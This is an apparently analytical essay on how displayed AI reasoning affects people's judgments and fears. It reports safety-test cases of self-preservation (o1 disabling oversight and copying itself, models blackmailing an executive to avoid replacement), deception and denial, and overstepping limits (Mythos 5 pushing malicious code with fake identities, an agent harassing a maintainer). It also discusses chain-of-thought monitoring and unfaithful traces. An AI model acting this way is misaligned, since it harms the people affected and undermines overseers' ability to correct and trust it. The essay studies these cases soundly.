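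Others treated the reasoning as a second opinion. One participant in the summary group checked the reasoning whenever they disagreed with the AI and wrote, "If I was not persuaded then I would stick with my answer". All three groups scored above the AI's five out of ten, so participants must have corrected some of its mistakes.

The researchers suggest that full traces encourage people to hand more of the work to the AI, since more of the people who saw them accepted answers with little checking. The difference is about 8 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 9, so it could be chance.

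People who agreed more strongly that they plan, monitor and evaluate their thinking when they work with AI overestimated their scores slightly more (a correlation of 0.18). Reporting these habits was therefore not a sign that someone judged their own performance accurately.

### Whether people take the AI's ability for their own

People often overestimate their scores without AI too. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave 452 people 20 LSAT problems and let about half of them use ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT solved 13.3 on average and believed they had solved 17.1, while those without it solved 9.7 and believed they had solved 13.6. Both groups overestimated by nearly the same amount, 3.8 problems with ChatGPT and 3.9 without.

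*Beyond the Steeper Curve* treats AI users' overestimation as direct evidence that AI separates how well people perform from how well they think they perform. The results from the group without AI make that evidence much weaker. In an earlier experiment in the same 2024 paper, AI users appeared about twice as biased as people without AI, but the comparison group came from another team's study. The difference disappeared when the researchers recruited their own comparison group.

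That earlier experiment also tested more directly whether people mistake the AI's ability for their own. Before starting, its 246 participants estimated that they would solve 11.6 of the 20 problems without AI. After working through all 20 with ChatGPT, they still estimated that they would have solved 11.6 without it, so using the AI had not raised their opinion of their unaided ability.

Participants did overestimate the AI, believing it would have solved nearly 18 problems alone, when it averaged 13.7. (A few people must have entered numbers above 20, which pushes their average up somewhat.) In the 2026 study, people who saw reasoning also overestimated the AI. They were about 77% confident in its answers, although it was right on only half of the problems. Anyone who adopts a wrong answer believing it is right will also overestimate their own score. Much of the overestimation may therefore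 come from trusting the AI's answers too much, and participants were asked how many problems they had solved "using the AI", which encouraged them to count those answers.

Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, found little sign that AI advice leaves people more confident in themselves once they stop receiving it. They had 300 people plan four events, such as a camping trip, and randomly gave about half of them AI advice on the second and third. Average self-confidence was no higher with advice than without it, although the paper concludes that advice raised people's confidence in their own planning. Advice only weakened the link between people's confidence before and after planning, so those who began unsure gained relatively more, and even this result was barely significant. When people planned the last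 event without help, those who had received advice earlier were no more confident than the rest.

The researchers had also removed several important steps from the advice to see whether people would notice. Plans made with the advice were more complete overall, but people who relied on it often left out the same steps.

Other studies have found that AI does distort how people judge aspects of their work other than their score. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), people expected simple tasks to take 43 seconds with AI, but they took 86. Without AI, people expected 99 seconds and took 94. They knew how fast they worked alone but greatly overestimated how much time AI would save. They made these predictions before doing the tasks, so fluent text can't have caused them.

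The fluency theory has better support in learning. *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) compared an ordinary chatbot with three designs meant to make people think harder. The 85 participants reported high understanding after using the ordinary chatbot but learned the least from it. Because the study compared whole designs, it does not show the effect of reasoning text alone. Still, a false sense of understanding may do more harm in learning than in a test taken with AI, because a student who stops studying too early will eventually have to manage without the chatbot.

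## When published reasoning raises alarm about AI

Most people come across an AI's disturbing reasoning as a sentence or two in a news story about a safety test. They have to judge how dangerous AI is rather than whether a single answer is right.

An alarming sentence from a model's reasoning usually reaches the public through researchers and then journalists. Researchers run a model many times, often in scenarios built to provoke bad behavior, and publish a few striking passages. Journalists quote one of these under a short headline. Readers don't see the runs in which nothing alarming happened, so they have to guess how often the model behaves this way and whether the behavior was intentional.

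Context can disappear as a story about AI spreads. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a story about GPT-4 that reached the New York Times. The model had supposedly tried to hire a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a test that keeps bots out, and had pretended to be blind. But a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing, because GPT-4 couldn't browse the web. The prompts aren't public, so outsiders can't tell whether the researcher also hinted at the lie.

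### How often an excerpt occurs

Suppose that a model writes an alarming passage in one run out of every 1,000. Each run then has a 0.999 chance of being unremarkable, and the chance that 1,000 independent runs include at least one alarming passage is:

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, or 63%

If a model writes an alarming passage in one run out of 1,000, the chance of seeing at least one in 5,000 runs is over 99%. A model that writes them in one run out of ten would also be almost certain to produce one. Someone who sees only the excerpt can't tell which of the two models wrote it, although the second writes such passages a hundred times as often.

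The calculation treats the rate as fixed. Real rates depend on the scenario, though, and researchers can search through scenarios as well as runs. An excerpt therefore shows that a behavior can happen, but readers also need to know its rate and the setup to judge how much to worry.

### o1 and the "at all cost" instruction

In 2024 the safety organization Apollo Research tested whether o1 and other models would act against their developers' wishes to achieve a goal. ChatGPT's users couldn't read o1's reasoning trace, so the public depended on what Apollo and OpenAI published.

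According to Transformer's *OpenAI's new model tried to avoid being shut down*, most of the reported cases began with a goal, such as protecting endangered species, and an instruction to achieve it "at all cost". The model then read that its developers wanted the opposite and would shut it down if it didn't comply. In 5% of these runs, it tried to disable an oversight mechanism. In a related test, it learned that a new model would replace it, and in 2% of runs it tried to copy itself over the replacement. It also denied knowing what had happened, although it had written privately about trying to "avoid detection".

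Without the "at all cost" instruction, o1 tried to disable oversight in under 1% of runs and never tried to copy itself. Transformer's article originally left out the instruction. Its author added the missing context on December 6 and apologized.

Other coverage went further. RBC-Ukraine's *Unpredictable AI* claimed in its headline that ChatGPT "escapes control during testing", although the article reported that o1 had made no such attempt in at least 95% of runs. The Express Tribune's *New chatgpt model o1 caught lying, avoiding shutdown in safety tests* (2024) mentioned the instruction in the text, but its subheading referred to the model's "apparent self-awareness", which the tests hadn't measured.

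Summerfield and colleagues argue that much of the alarm over results like these comes from the cover story. If a model were instructed to recommend one dessert and then read that another was better, it might also waver between the two, and nobody would call that a threat to humanity. The comparison is useful but incomplete, because wavering about oversight can do more damage. Transformer also points out that telling a model to achieve a goal at all costs is quite normal, so somebody is bound to do it outside a laboratory.

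### Claude and the blackmail experiments

In 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 had blackmailed a fictional executive to avoid being replaced. Willison noted in *Agentic Misalignment* that the finding attracted a lot of media attention. Anthropic then tested 16 models from several companies.

In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, the model managed email for an invented company and had a goal, usually to serve American interests. The emails showed that the company was abandoning this goal and would replace the model that afternoon, and that the executive in charge was having an affair. Anthropic told the models to deliberate before acting, so some of the published "reasoning" came from models without special training in reasoning. GPT-4.5 wrote that using the affair was "the best strategic move at this stage". Grok 3 Beta described the same option as "risky and unethical" but possibly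 the most effective.

These passages were not rare exceptions, since Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 96 of 100 runs. But Anthropic had repeatedly revised the prompts to make harmful behavior by two Claude models more likely, and had tried to remove every other way for the model to protect its goal. In this case, the selection was mainly in the choice of scenario.

Small changes to the scenario made a great difference to some models.

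| Model | Blackmail: replacement and conflicting goals | Blackmail: replacement only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | About 0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 79% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | About 0% |

No model blackmailed anyone when there was neither a threat of replacement nor a conflict between goals, though zero cases in 100 runs still allows for a true rate of up to about 3%. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek R1 behaved very differently when the model's goal no longer conflicted with the company's, but a reader who saw only the first column would think them equally dangerous.

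Anthropic also asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. The model blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. This weakens the objection that the model was only playing along with an obvious fiction. But Anthropic acknowledges that it can't be sure, because the model's stated reasoning may not reflect its actual reasoning.

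Some press coverage did report the limits. Fortune (2025) reported Anthropic's statement that it had "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm" and that real situations usually offer more options.

An excerpt can also keep circulating after the model that wrote it has been replaced. According to Enterprise DNA, Claude models since Haiku 4.5 have had a 0% blackmail rate on the blackmail test after changes to their training. The Jerusalem Post reports that Anthropic still considers the problem unsolved. This is sensible because a model can pass a well-known test and still misbehave in a situation that nobody has tested.

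### Grok 4 and Elon Musk's opinions

In July 2025, users of xAI's Grok 4 noticed on their own, from the reasoning it displayed, that it looked up the opinions of Elon Musk, xAI's owner, before answering some controversial questions, which was alarming. Engadget's *Grok 4 reportedly checks Elon Musk's views before offering its opinion* (2025) quotes the model as writing that "alignment with Elon Musk's view is considered".

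In *Grok*, Willison (2025) describes asking Grok for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Grok searched for Musk's posts on his first attempt, which would be very unlikely if it did so only once in 1,000 tries. People who didn't see such a search were probably less likely to write about it, but TechCrunch also reproduced the behavior on several topics, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025). In one answer about the conflict, 54 of Grok's 64 citations concerned Musk.

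None of these reports gives an overall rate. Willison wrote that Grok "sometimes" did this, while AFP's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* (2025) used "frequently". The headline of The Journal's *Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views before answering questions* had no such qualifier and didn't mention that the questions were controversial. Someone who read only that headline might think Grok checks Musk's views before answering any question.

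The searches were real and users could see them listed, but the reason for them was harder to establish. Willison thought the behavior was probably unintended, according to *New Grok AI model surprises experts by checking Elon Musk's views*, though it was natural to suspect that Musk had ordered it. xAI said the searches happened because Grok, when asked what it thought, inferred that it should agree with xAI or Musk. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that the company changed Grok's instructions by July 15, less than a week after the first reports.

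xAI had an interest in this explanation, and the trace could neither confirm nor refute it. Still, the alarm was largely justified. The displayed reasoning led people to a real problem that others could check and the company could fix.

### Mythos 5 and the attack on real developers

In July 2026, an AI model attacked real people during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. AISI had given several models a hacking challenge on a simulated network, deliberately leaving internet access open and switching off the developers' filters against misuse. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the models took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting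 harm.

The behavior was common for Mythos 5, which took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35 runs, and the other five models did so in none of their 44. AISI says most of the 19 actions were part of a single sustained effort by one agent. Readers could not easily guess this from the title of Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree*.

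The setup explains some of what happened. In a number of runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the task. But it also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions, and nobody had told it to deceive anyone. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) included the test conditions and AISI's uncertainty about when the agent understood that its actions were real.

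AISI's researchers later replayed the situation in simulations. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report that the model frequently reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, and gave invalid justifications for this. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

Headlines made this sound like cruelty. Tech Times UK's *AI Showed No Mercy, Continuing Its Cyberattack* (2026) and Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026) both imply that the model knew it was hurting people and carried on. The replays partly support this, but even if a model answers a direct question correctly, its reasoning may never address that question while it works. There is also evidence of error, as iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber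 test* reports that the model mistook two unconnected developers for legitimate targets because of coincidental matches.

In this case, Mythos 5's reasoning was less alarming than its behavior. A reader who believed the reasoning would have concluded that no real person was in danger. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behavior as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated.

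### Choosing what to divide by

A published rate can mislead too, because it depends on which runs are counted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during tests. Anthropic found the first three among about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It found the fourth in transcripts that the first search had missed. It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others as serious.

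| Runs or transcripts searched | Cases | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's runs of Mythos 5 | 9 in 43 | About 1 in 5 |
| Anthropic's first search of cybersecurity tests | 3 in 141,000 | 1 in 47,000 |
| Anthropic's wider search | 4 in 481 million | 1 in 120 million |

The three rows cover different models and cases of varying severity, so they don't measure the same risk. But a critic could accurately quote the first row, and a company could accurately quote the last. Most of the transcripts behind the last row probably involved neither a hacking task nor an internet connection, so that row is a poor guide to how Claude behaves when it has both. The first row isn't a good guide to ordinary requests either, such as help with a letter.

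### Inferring intent from the words

People readily attribute a mind to text that sounds like someone thinking aloud, and an alarming excerpt may even describe a plan and the reasons for it. Summerfield and colleagues compare a language model to an actor who can play a gangster convincingly without revealing much about what he wants or how he behaves offstage.

They also object that researchers themselves describe these models as acting on purpose. In its account of the blackmail experiments, Anthropic says the models "calculated" that harm was the best path, and argues that they understood the ethics and chose harm anyway. This wording makes it easy for journalists to distort the report by repeating such claims without Anthropic's warning about faithfulness.

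When a model writes that blackmail would work and then sends a threat, the text predicts the action, whatever caused either of them. This is a good reason to monitor such text, but a weaker reason to believe that the model wanted to survive, since the same words could come from imitating stories about rogue AI. Apollo, quoted in Transformer, responds that a model role-playing an evil AI could still do real harm. The model's intent may therefore matter less for safety than for predicting how it will behave in other situations.

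### When rare behavior matters

A low rate isn't always reassuring. Futurism argued that 2% was a meaningful proportion for o1 because millions of people use the software. That is right in principle, but the 2% applied only to runs in which o1 had an extreme instruction and had read that it would be replaced. A better estimate would be:

expected cases = number of uses × share of uses that resemble the test × rate in the test

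If people used a model 100 million times, and one use in a million resembled the test, there would be 100 such uses, and a 2% rate would produce two cases. Two cases would be trivial if the model only wrote something rude, but far too many if it controlled a hospital's equipment. The share of uses that resemble the test is usually the least certain of these figures, and none of the coverage described here estimates it.

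Concern is also better founded when actions match the reasoning. In the o1 and blackmail tests, the models acted, but in situations researchers had made up. Grok did search for Musk's posts, and Mythos 5 did try to deceive a stranger. Anthropic (2026) describes a case that no evaluator had designed. An AI agent had offered a change to matplotlib, a software library, and when a maintainer rejected it, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. One case can't show how often this happens, and the agent's instructions would matter here too. But it makes coercion by AI agents harder to dismiss as a product of artificial tests.

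According to AISI (2026), the Mythos 5 incident should also be taken seriously because people increasingly leave models to carry out long tasks unsupervised. A human maintainer reviewed the malicious code and stopped it, and AISI notes that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

### Evidence on what readers conclude

No experiment seems to have directly tested how people respond to excerpts like these. A direct test would need to show some people a story with the excerpt and others the same story without it, then measure how much risk they see, what intentions they attribute to the model and whether they support regulation.

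The closest evidence comes from *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026). As part of the study, 97 Americans without a computer science background read three articles about the dangers of AI. One was an excerpt from Anthropic's account of the blackmail experiments. The excerpt included Claude's threat to the executive but none of its reasoning, along with Anthropic's statements that the scenarios were artificial and that it knew of no real cases.

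Afterwards, people rated AI's effect on society 0.40 points lower on a five-point scale, and their faith in safety testing fell by 0.32 points. Both changes were larger than chance would be likely to produce. People who read neutral articles about AI instead became slightly more positive on both measures. Alarming news can therefore change opinions in one sitting, at least briefly, but the study can't separate the effect of the blackmail story from that of the other two articles.

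The result on losing control of AI is harder to interpret. Agreement that humans might lose control fell by 0.14 points after people read the alarming articles, a change the researchers consider inconclusive. But people rated different statements before and after reading, and agreement fell by more (0.29 and 0.41 points) among those who read neutral articles about language models. The second set of statements may simply have been harder to agree with. If so, the alarming articles may have made people more worried about losing control than they would otherwise have been.

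In the study's main experiment, the neutral articles described AI in human terms for some readers and as a tool for others. The wording made little or no difference on 12 of 13 measures, and the result for the other was inconclusive. Human-like wording may therefore matter less than critics fear. But Hou and colleagues didn't test factual claims about what a model knew, such as a headline that it "ignored" harm.

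Prior knowledge may affect how much people's views change. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people who attended a discussion at Harvard in March 2026 about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to human extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Among those with little prior familiarity, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it.

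These people had chosen to attend and were already far more worried than the general public, so their answers are weak evidence of public opinion. They also heard a talk, a debate and answers to questions, which is very different from reading one quoted sentence. But if excerpts affect readers similarly, they will most influence people who know too little about the tests to ask how often the behavior occurred.

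## When displayed reasoning reassures people about AI

Most of the reasoning that chatbot users see is routine, such as checking a sum or working out which recipe suits a vegetarian. Journalists rarely write about it, but regular users may see it every day, and it could make them feel safer about AI than the evidence justifies.

Displayed reasoning could reassure people in three ways. They may see nothing worrying in a trace and conclude that nothing worrying influenced the answer. They may read a cleaned-up summary and think they have seen everything the model wrote. Or they may skip the text and take its presence as a sign that the company has nothing to hide.

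### What a harmless-looking trace is worth

Suppose that a hidden influence, such as a hint planted in the question, sways 20% of a model's answers, and that the trace mentions the influence a quarter of the time. Out of 1,000 answers, the influence sways 200. Fifty of their traces mention it and 150 don't. The traces for the other 800 answers have no influence to mention. A reader who finds no mention of an influence therefore has one of 950 traces, and the chance that something swayed the answer anyway is:

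150 ÷ (150 + 800) ≈ 16%

Before the reader looked at the trace, the chance was 20%. A page of sensible-looking working may feel far more reassuring than that.

The 20% is invented. The quarter is the rate at which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned hints in Anthropic's 2025 experiment, so it describes an old model answering contrived quiz questions. Other rates give very different results. If p is the share of answers that the influence sways and d is the disclosure rate (how often the trace mentions it), the chance that remains after a silent trace is:

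p(1 − d) ÷ (1 − pd)

*Lie to Me* tested 12 open models in 2026 and found overall disclosure rates from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

| Model | Disclosure rate | Chance of a hidden influence after a silent trace |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models trained to exploit hints, in most tests | Under 2% | Almost 20% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% | 15.8% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 13.1% |
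| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 2.5% |

If a trace from DeepSeek's model mentions no such hint, that is good evidence that none swayed the answer. But few users know how often their model discloses hints, and researchers don't agree on it either. Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, ran over 9,000 tests on 11 leading models and found that they almost never mentioned hints unprompted. Whether researchers check the traces or the final answers may explain part of the disagreement, since the models in *Lie to Me* mentioned hints far more often in their traces.

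How often a model mentions an influence also depends on the kind of influence. *Lie to Me* describes a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek R1 mentioned harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2%. But in Anthropic's experiment, R1 mentioned the group of hints that included unauthorized access only 19% of the time, so a trace that doesn't mention harmful hints isn't very reassuring.

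Users could ask the model whether anything influenced it. The models Mehta tested reported noticing hints when asked directly. But when Mehta required them to report hints, they also reported some that didn't exist and answered less accurately.

Training can make a trace look harmless too. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic reported that a technical error had exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function, the part of training that scores a model's attempts. The error affected Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI had tried to avoid this kind of training pressure on o1's traces, because it could lower the disclosure rate without making a model safer.

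### Reading one trace and reading thousands

A low disclosure rate is much less of a problem for someone who reads many traces. Suppose a model does something wrong in 1% of its runs, and this shows up in the trace in a quarter of those. A user who reads one trace has a 0.25% chance of seeing a disclosure. A specialist who reads 1,000 has about a 92% chance of seeing at least one, and can then check whether the model did the same thing in runs where it didn't show up in the trace.

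Unlike a user who sees only one summary, specialists can also compare the full trace with what the model did, or run the model again without the suspected influence. Anthropic calls the chain of thought "a boon" for safety researchers because it can contain things the model leaves out of its answer, which helps them spot deception.

The public has good reason to worry somewhat less about AI if independent specialists have read many full traces, checked them against the model's actions and found little misconduct. That reason is weaker if the model rarely writes about its misconduct. If it does so in only 2% of cases, a specialist's chance of finding an admission in 1,000 traces falls to about 18%.

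*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for misleading reasoning in response to naturally worded questions without planted hints. It found some cases, but they were rare, and most of the reasoning was faithful and informative. It concludes that reasoning traces are better for flagging unreliable answers than for confirming good ones. A reader who is reassured because a trace looks fine is therefore relying on it for the purpose it serves less well.

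### What companies have said about visible reasoning

When Anthropic began showing Claude's raw thinking in February 2025, it listed "Trust" as the first benefit. According to *Claude's extended thinking* (2025), watching Claude think makes it "easier to understand and check its answers".

In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that it didn't know for certain whether the displayed text represented what was going on in the model. Its research suggested that models "very often" base decisions on factors they don't mention, so the company could not use the text to make strong arguments that a model was safe. It also called the display a research preview. The announcement as a whole gave a fair account, but people can use the app without ever seeing it.

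Anthropic also planned to tell users when the app hid part of the thinking because it was potentially dangerous. Users would see a notice that the remaining thinking was unavailable. A summary leaves out far more without showing where something is missing.

Anthropic's argument about trust applied to raw thinking, and it is weaker for the summaries that replaced it. In its developer guide, Anthropic wrote that summarized thinking keeps "the full intelligence benefits." That may be true of Claude's answers, since the model still does all the thinking, but it doesn't mean that readers can check those answers as well from a summary as from the raw thinking.

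Google made a similar distinction when it replaced Gemini's raw thoughts with summaries. Logan Kilpatrick called the change "purely cosmetic", according to VentureBeat, because it didn't affect the model's performance. But one user in the *Massive Regression* thread lost useful criticism, because the raw thoughts had included flaws in the user's work that the polite final answer left out.

That user also wrote that the raw text showed what Gemini "truly thinks", a stronger claim than Anthropic had made for Claude. Kambhampati and colleagues object that developers have encouraged such beliefs by presenting the text as a form of transparency.

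### Whether users know they are reading a summary

A summary can leave out the sentence that would have worried a reader. Suppose DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale's traces mention an influence 89.9% of the time, but a summarizer keeps only half of those mentions. Readers of the summary would then see the influence mentioned only about 45% of the time. When the summary mentions no influence, the chance that there was a hidden one is about 12%, compared with 2.5% when the full trace mentions none. A reader who mistook the summary for the trace would be much too confident that there was no hidden influence.

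No survey seems to have asked ordinary users whether they know the difference between a model's reasoning and a summary of it, so the evidence is anecdotal and comes from technical people. In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, McCanna describes searching for Claude's reasoning in the log files of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. He found a 600-character encrypted signature but no text, and learned from the documentation that the thinking on his screen was a summary. He called the documentation "awfully indirect". The sentence he quotes does say that users get a summary, but it is in a developer guide, and even he read it only after the log files had puzzled him.

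Some programmers know that the reasoning they see is a summary. When Boris Cherny of Anthropic mentioned the summaries on the forum Hacker News, where he posts as bcherny, someone immediately asked to see the actual thinking instead. People who use a chatbot for recipes and homework have less reason to find out.

### Whether a warning would help

A company could label the displayed reasoning with a warning such as "This is a summary and may leave out important reasoning". No experiment seems to have tested such a label, and studies of other warnings give only indirect evidence.

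The closest is the hiring experiment in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025). The researchers gave participants a crucial fact about each candidate, their personality fit, and told them the AI didn't have it. The table compares how often participants agreed with the AI before and after they learned this fact.

| What people saw | Agreement without the extra information | Agreement with it | Fall |
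|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 88.7% | 77.3% | 11.4 points |
| Brief reasoning | 90.0% | 81.3% | 8.7 points |
| Longer reasoning | 90.7% | 81.7% | 9.0 points |

People became more willing to overrule the AI, but less so when they could see its reasoning. The experiment can't separate the effect of the warning from that of the information itself. And the warning was about what the AI didn't know, not whether the displayed text was complete.

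In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) studied general disclaimers, such as "may be inaccurate or incomplete". Fifty-two people rated short passages about finance, medicine and AI, some with a disclaimer and some without. Trust was high overall, at 3.94 out of 5, and Todkar concludes that disclaimers do little to reduce it. One participant said a disclaimer increased their confidence because it made the AI seem aware of its limits.

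This evidence is weak because the trust ratings are reported by subject and persuasive wording, not by whether the passage had a disclaimer. People also rated the disclaimer's influence on them at 3.12 out of 5 when there was no disclaimer, and at 3.23 to 3.40 when there was one, so these ratings can't be accurate reports of its effect. Still, labeling a summary as incomplete could plausibly make a company seem more honest and leave readers just as confident in the text.

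### When the display itself seems open

Many users may never read the reasoning. Kilpatrick said the share of people who read thoughts in the Gemini app is "very small", and Cherny said of Claude Code that "most people don't look at it". Both were defending a decision to show less, and neither gave a figure. If they are right, the content of the reasoning directly reassures few people. A panel labeled "thinking" could still make the product seem open.

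Cox and colleagues provide the best evidence that people can see transparency where there is little. Their chatbot's displayed "thinking" only described its values, but some participants praised it as transparent. One appreciated seeing the "thought process in formulating the answer". Another wrote that it "affirmed that its information was based on what it considered reliable sources". The researchers had told the model to emphasize reliable knowledge, but participants could not check from the text whether the advice was based on any.

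Only the expert-sounding text clearly raised scores for understanding and trust. The emotionally supportive text raised them by less than 4 points out of 100, which could easily be due to chance. Participants judged only the chatbot, not whether its maker seemed honest, so the study doesn't show that people extend their trust to the company.

A display can also backfire. Some participants expected detailed, personal advice after reading the chatbot's "thinking" and were disappointed by a short, generic reply.

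### When hidden reasoning makes people suspicious

If visible reasoning makes a company seem open, hiding it could suggest a cover-up. In early 2026, Anthropic stopped displaying Claude's thinking by default in Claude Code. Many users felt that Claude had become worse at programming. One user who wrote a detailed complaint alleged on Hacker News that Anthropic had cut the amount of thinking to about a tenth and hidden the text "so no one could notice".

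Cherny replied that hiding the thinking saved time and had no effect on how much Claude thought. He said two other changes did affect this: Claude now decided how long to think, and Anthropic had lowered the default effort setting to medium.

After weeks of what Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, called a user backlash, Anthropic published *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. It attributed the decline to the lower effort setting, a bug that kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning, and an instruction to keep replies short. It said Anthropic never intentionally degrades its models. It called a change to Claude Code's thinking display unrelated, although that change had happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so Anthropic's testers missed it.

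The complaints were "grounded in real problems" (Willison, 2026). Users were right that Claude Code had become worse and that reduced reasoning was partly to blame, but nothing in these accounts shows that Anthropic hid the text to conceal this. One user wrote on Hacker News, "We can't really know what the truth is". With the thinking hidden, users had little way to tell an honest mistake from a cover-up.

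These were paying programmers who had seen the reasoning before and noticed that it was gone. In the study by Cox and colleagues, people who saw no "thinking" complained that the chatbot was boring, made minimal effort or took no interest in them. The paper reports no complaints that the chatbot was hiding something, but these participants had no reason to think there was anything to hide.

The hiring experiment came closer to testing hidden reasoning, because the group that saw no reasoning knew that the AI was "thinking" and agreed with it less often. Suspicion could have lowered their agreement, or the arguments could have raised everyone else's, but the researchers didn't ask. Nobody seems to have run the experiment needed to measure suspicion, which would tell some people that a company is withholding the model's reasoning and compare them with people who see the same answers but aren't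 told this.

### Effects on beliefs about AI risk

None of these studies asked people how dangerous they think AI is or whether they think companies can control it, and their trust in a chatbot's advice doesn't reveal their views on either.

There is some evidence that ordinary information about AI can reassure people. In the study by Hou and colleagues, readers of neutral articles became slightly more positive about AI's effect on society, but those articles did not show AI reasoning. Any reassurance from displayed reasoning might also build up over months of uneventful use, in which case a single-session study would not detect it.

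A better test would randomly assign regular users to see full traces, summaries or only answers for several weeks. Researchers would ask them before and after how likely they think serious harm from AI is, how well companies can control their models and whether governments should regulate AI. Users may come to think that a model's makers understand it after watching it reason sensibly every day, or they may become less willing to let AI run anything important after watching it lose track of a simple task.

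## Ways of showing reasoning that help people judge answers

Showing people more about an AI's advice doesn't necessarily help them judge it. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) concludes that richer displays did not help people tell correct advice from wrong advice. People followed more of the correct advice with one display than with another (77.4% compared with 67.8%), but they also overruled less of the wrong advice (35.4% compared with 43.8%).

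Some designs have been better at helping people judge answers. They change what the display contains, how hard it is to check, or whether people think about the question before they see the AI's answer.

### Sources and contradictions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Sunnie Kim and colleagues tested links to sources. They asked 308 American adults eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, and showed them replies from an invented AI called Theta, which was right half the time. Some replies contained only an answer. Others added a one-paragraph explanation, three links, or both.

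| What the reply included | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 points |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 points |

Discrimination is negative in the first two rows because the team chose questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. Theta's wrong answers therefore often sounded more plausible than its right ones.

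Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Sources lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 10 points without lowering acceptance of right ones. But when people saw both sources and an explanation, they accepted wrong answers almost as often as when they saw neither.

Most people (189 of the 308) never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened one reached the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. Nearly two-thirds of those who clicked still accepted the wrong answer. More careful people may have been more likely to click, so the links may not explain the whole difference. Theta's links were also real and mostly accurate, while chatbots sometimes supply irrelevant or invented ones.

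Three of Theta's twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. People accepted 69.7% of the answers with a contradictory explanation and 83.3% of those with a consistent one. But the contradictions occurred in only three questions, and people may have found those answers easier to doubt anyway. Kim and colleagues suggest that chatbots could highlight contradictions. This might help, since people accepted most of the answers even when the explanation contradicted itself.

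Asking the AI for more explanation seems less useful. In a smaller study by the same team, 16 people answered questions with ChatGPT, then tried again with suggested prompts, such as asking why its answer might be wrong. They kept their first answer in 44 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8.

### Formats that make mistakes easier to find

In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tried to make reasoning easier to check without changing it. They gave 125 American undergraduates ten worked solutions to school math problems. Nine of the solutions contained a planted mistake, and the students had to say whether each solution was correct and identify any wrong step.

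One group read plain text. The others used interactive formats, which showed the problem and a short summary of it beside the solution and gave each quantity its own color. Students could move through the solution with buttons.

| Format | Solutions judged correctly | Wrong steps located | Seconds per solution |
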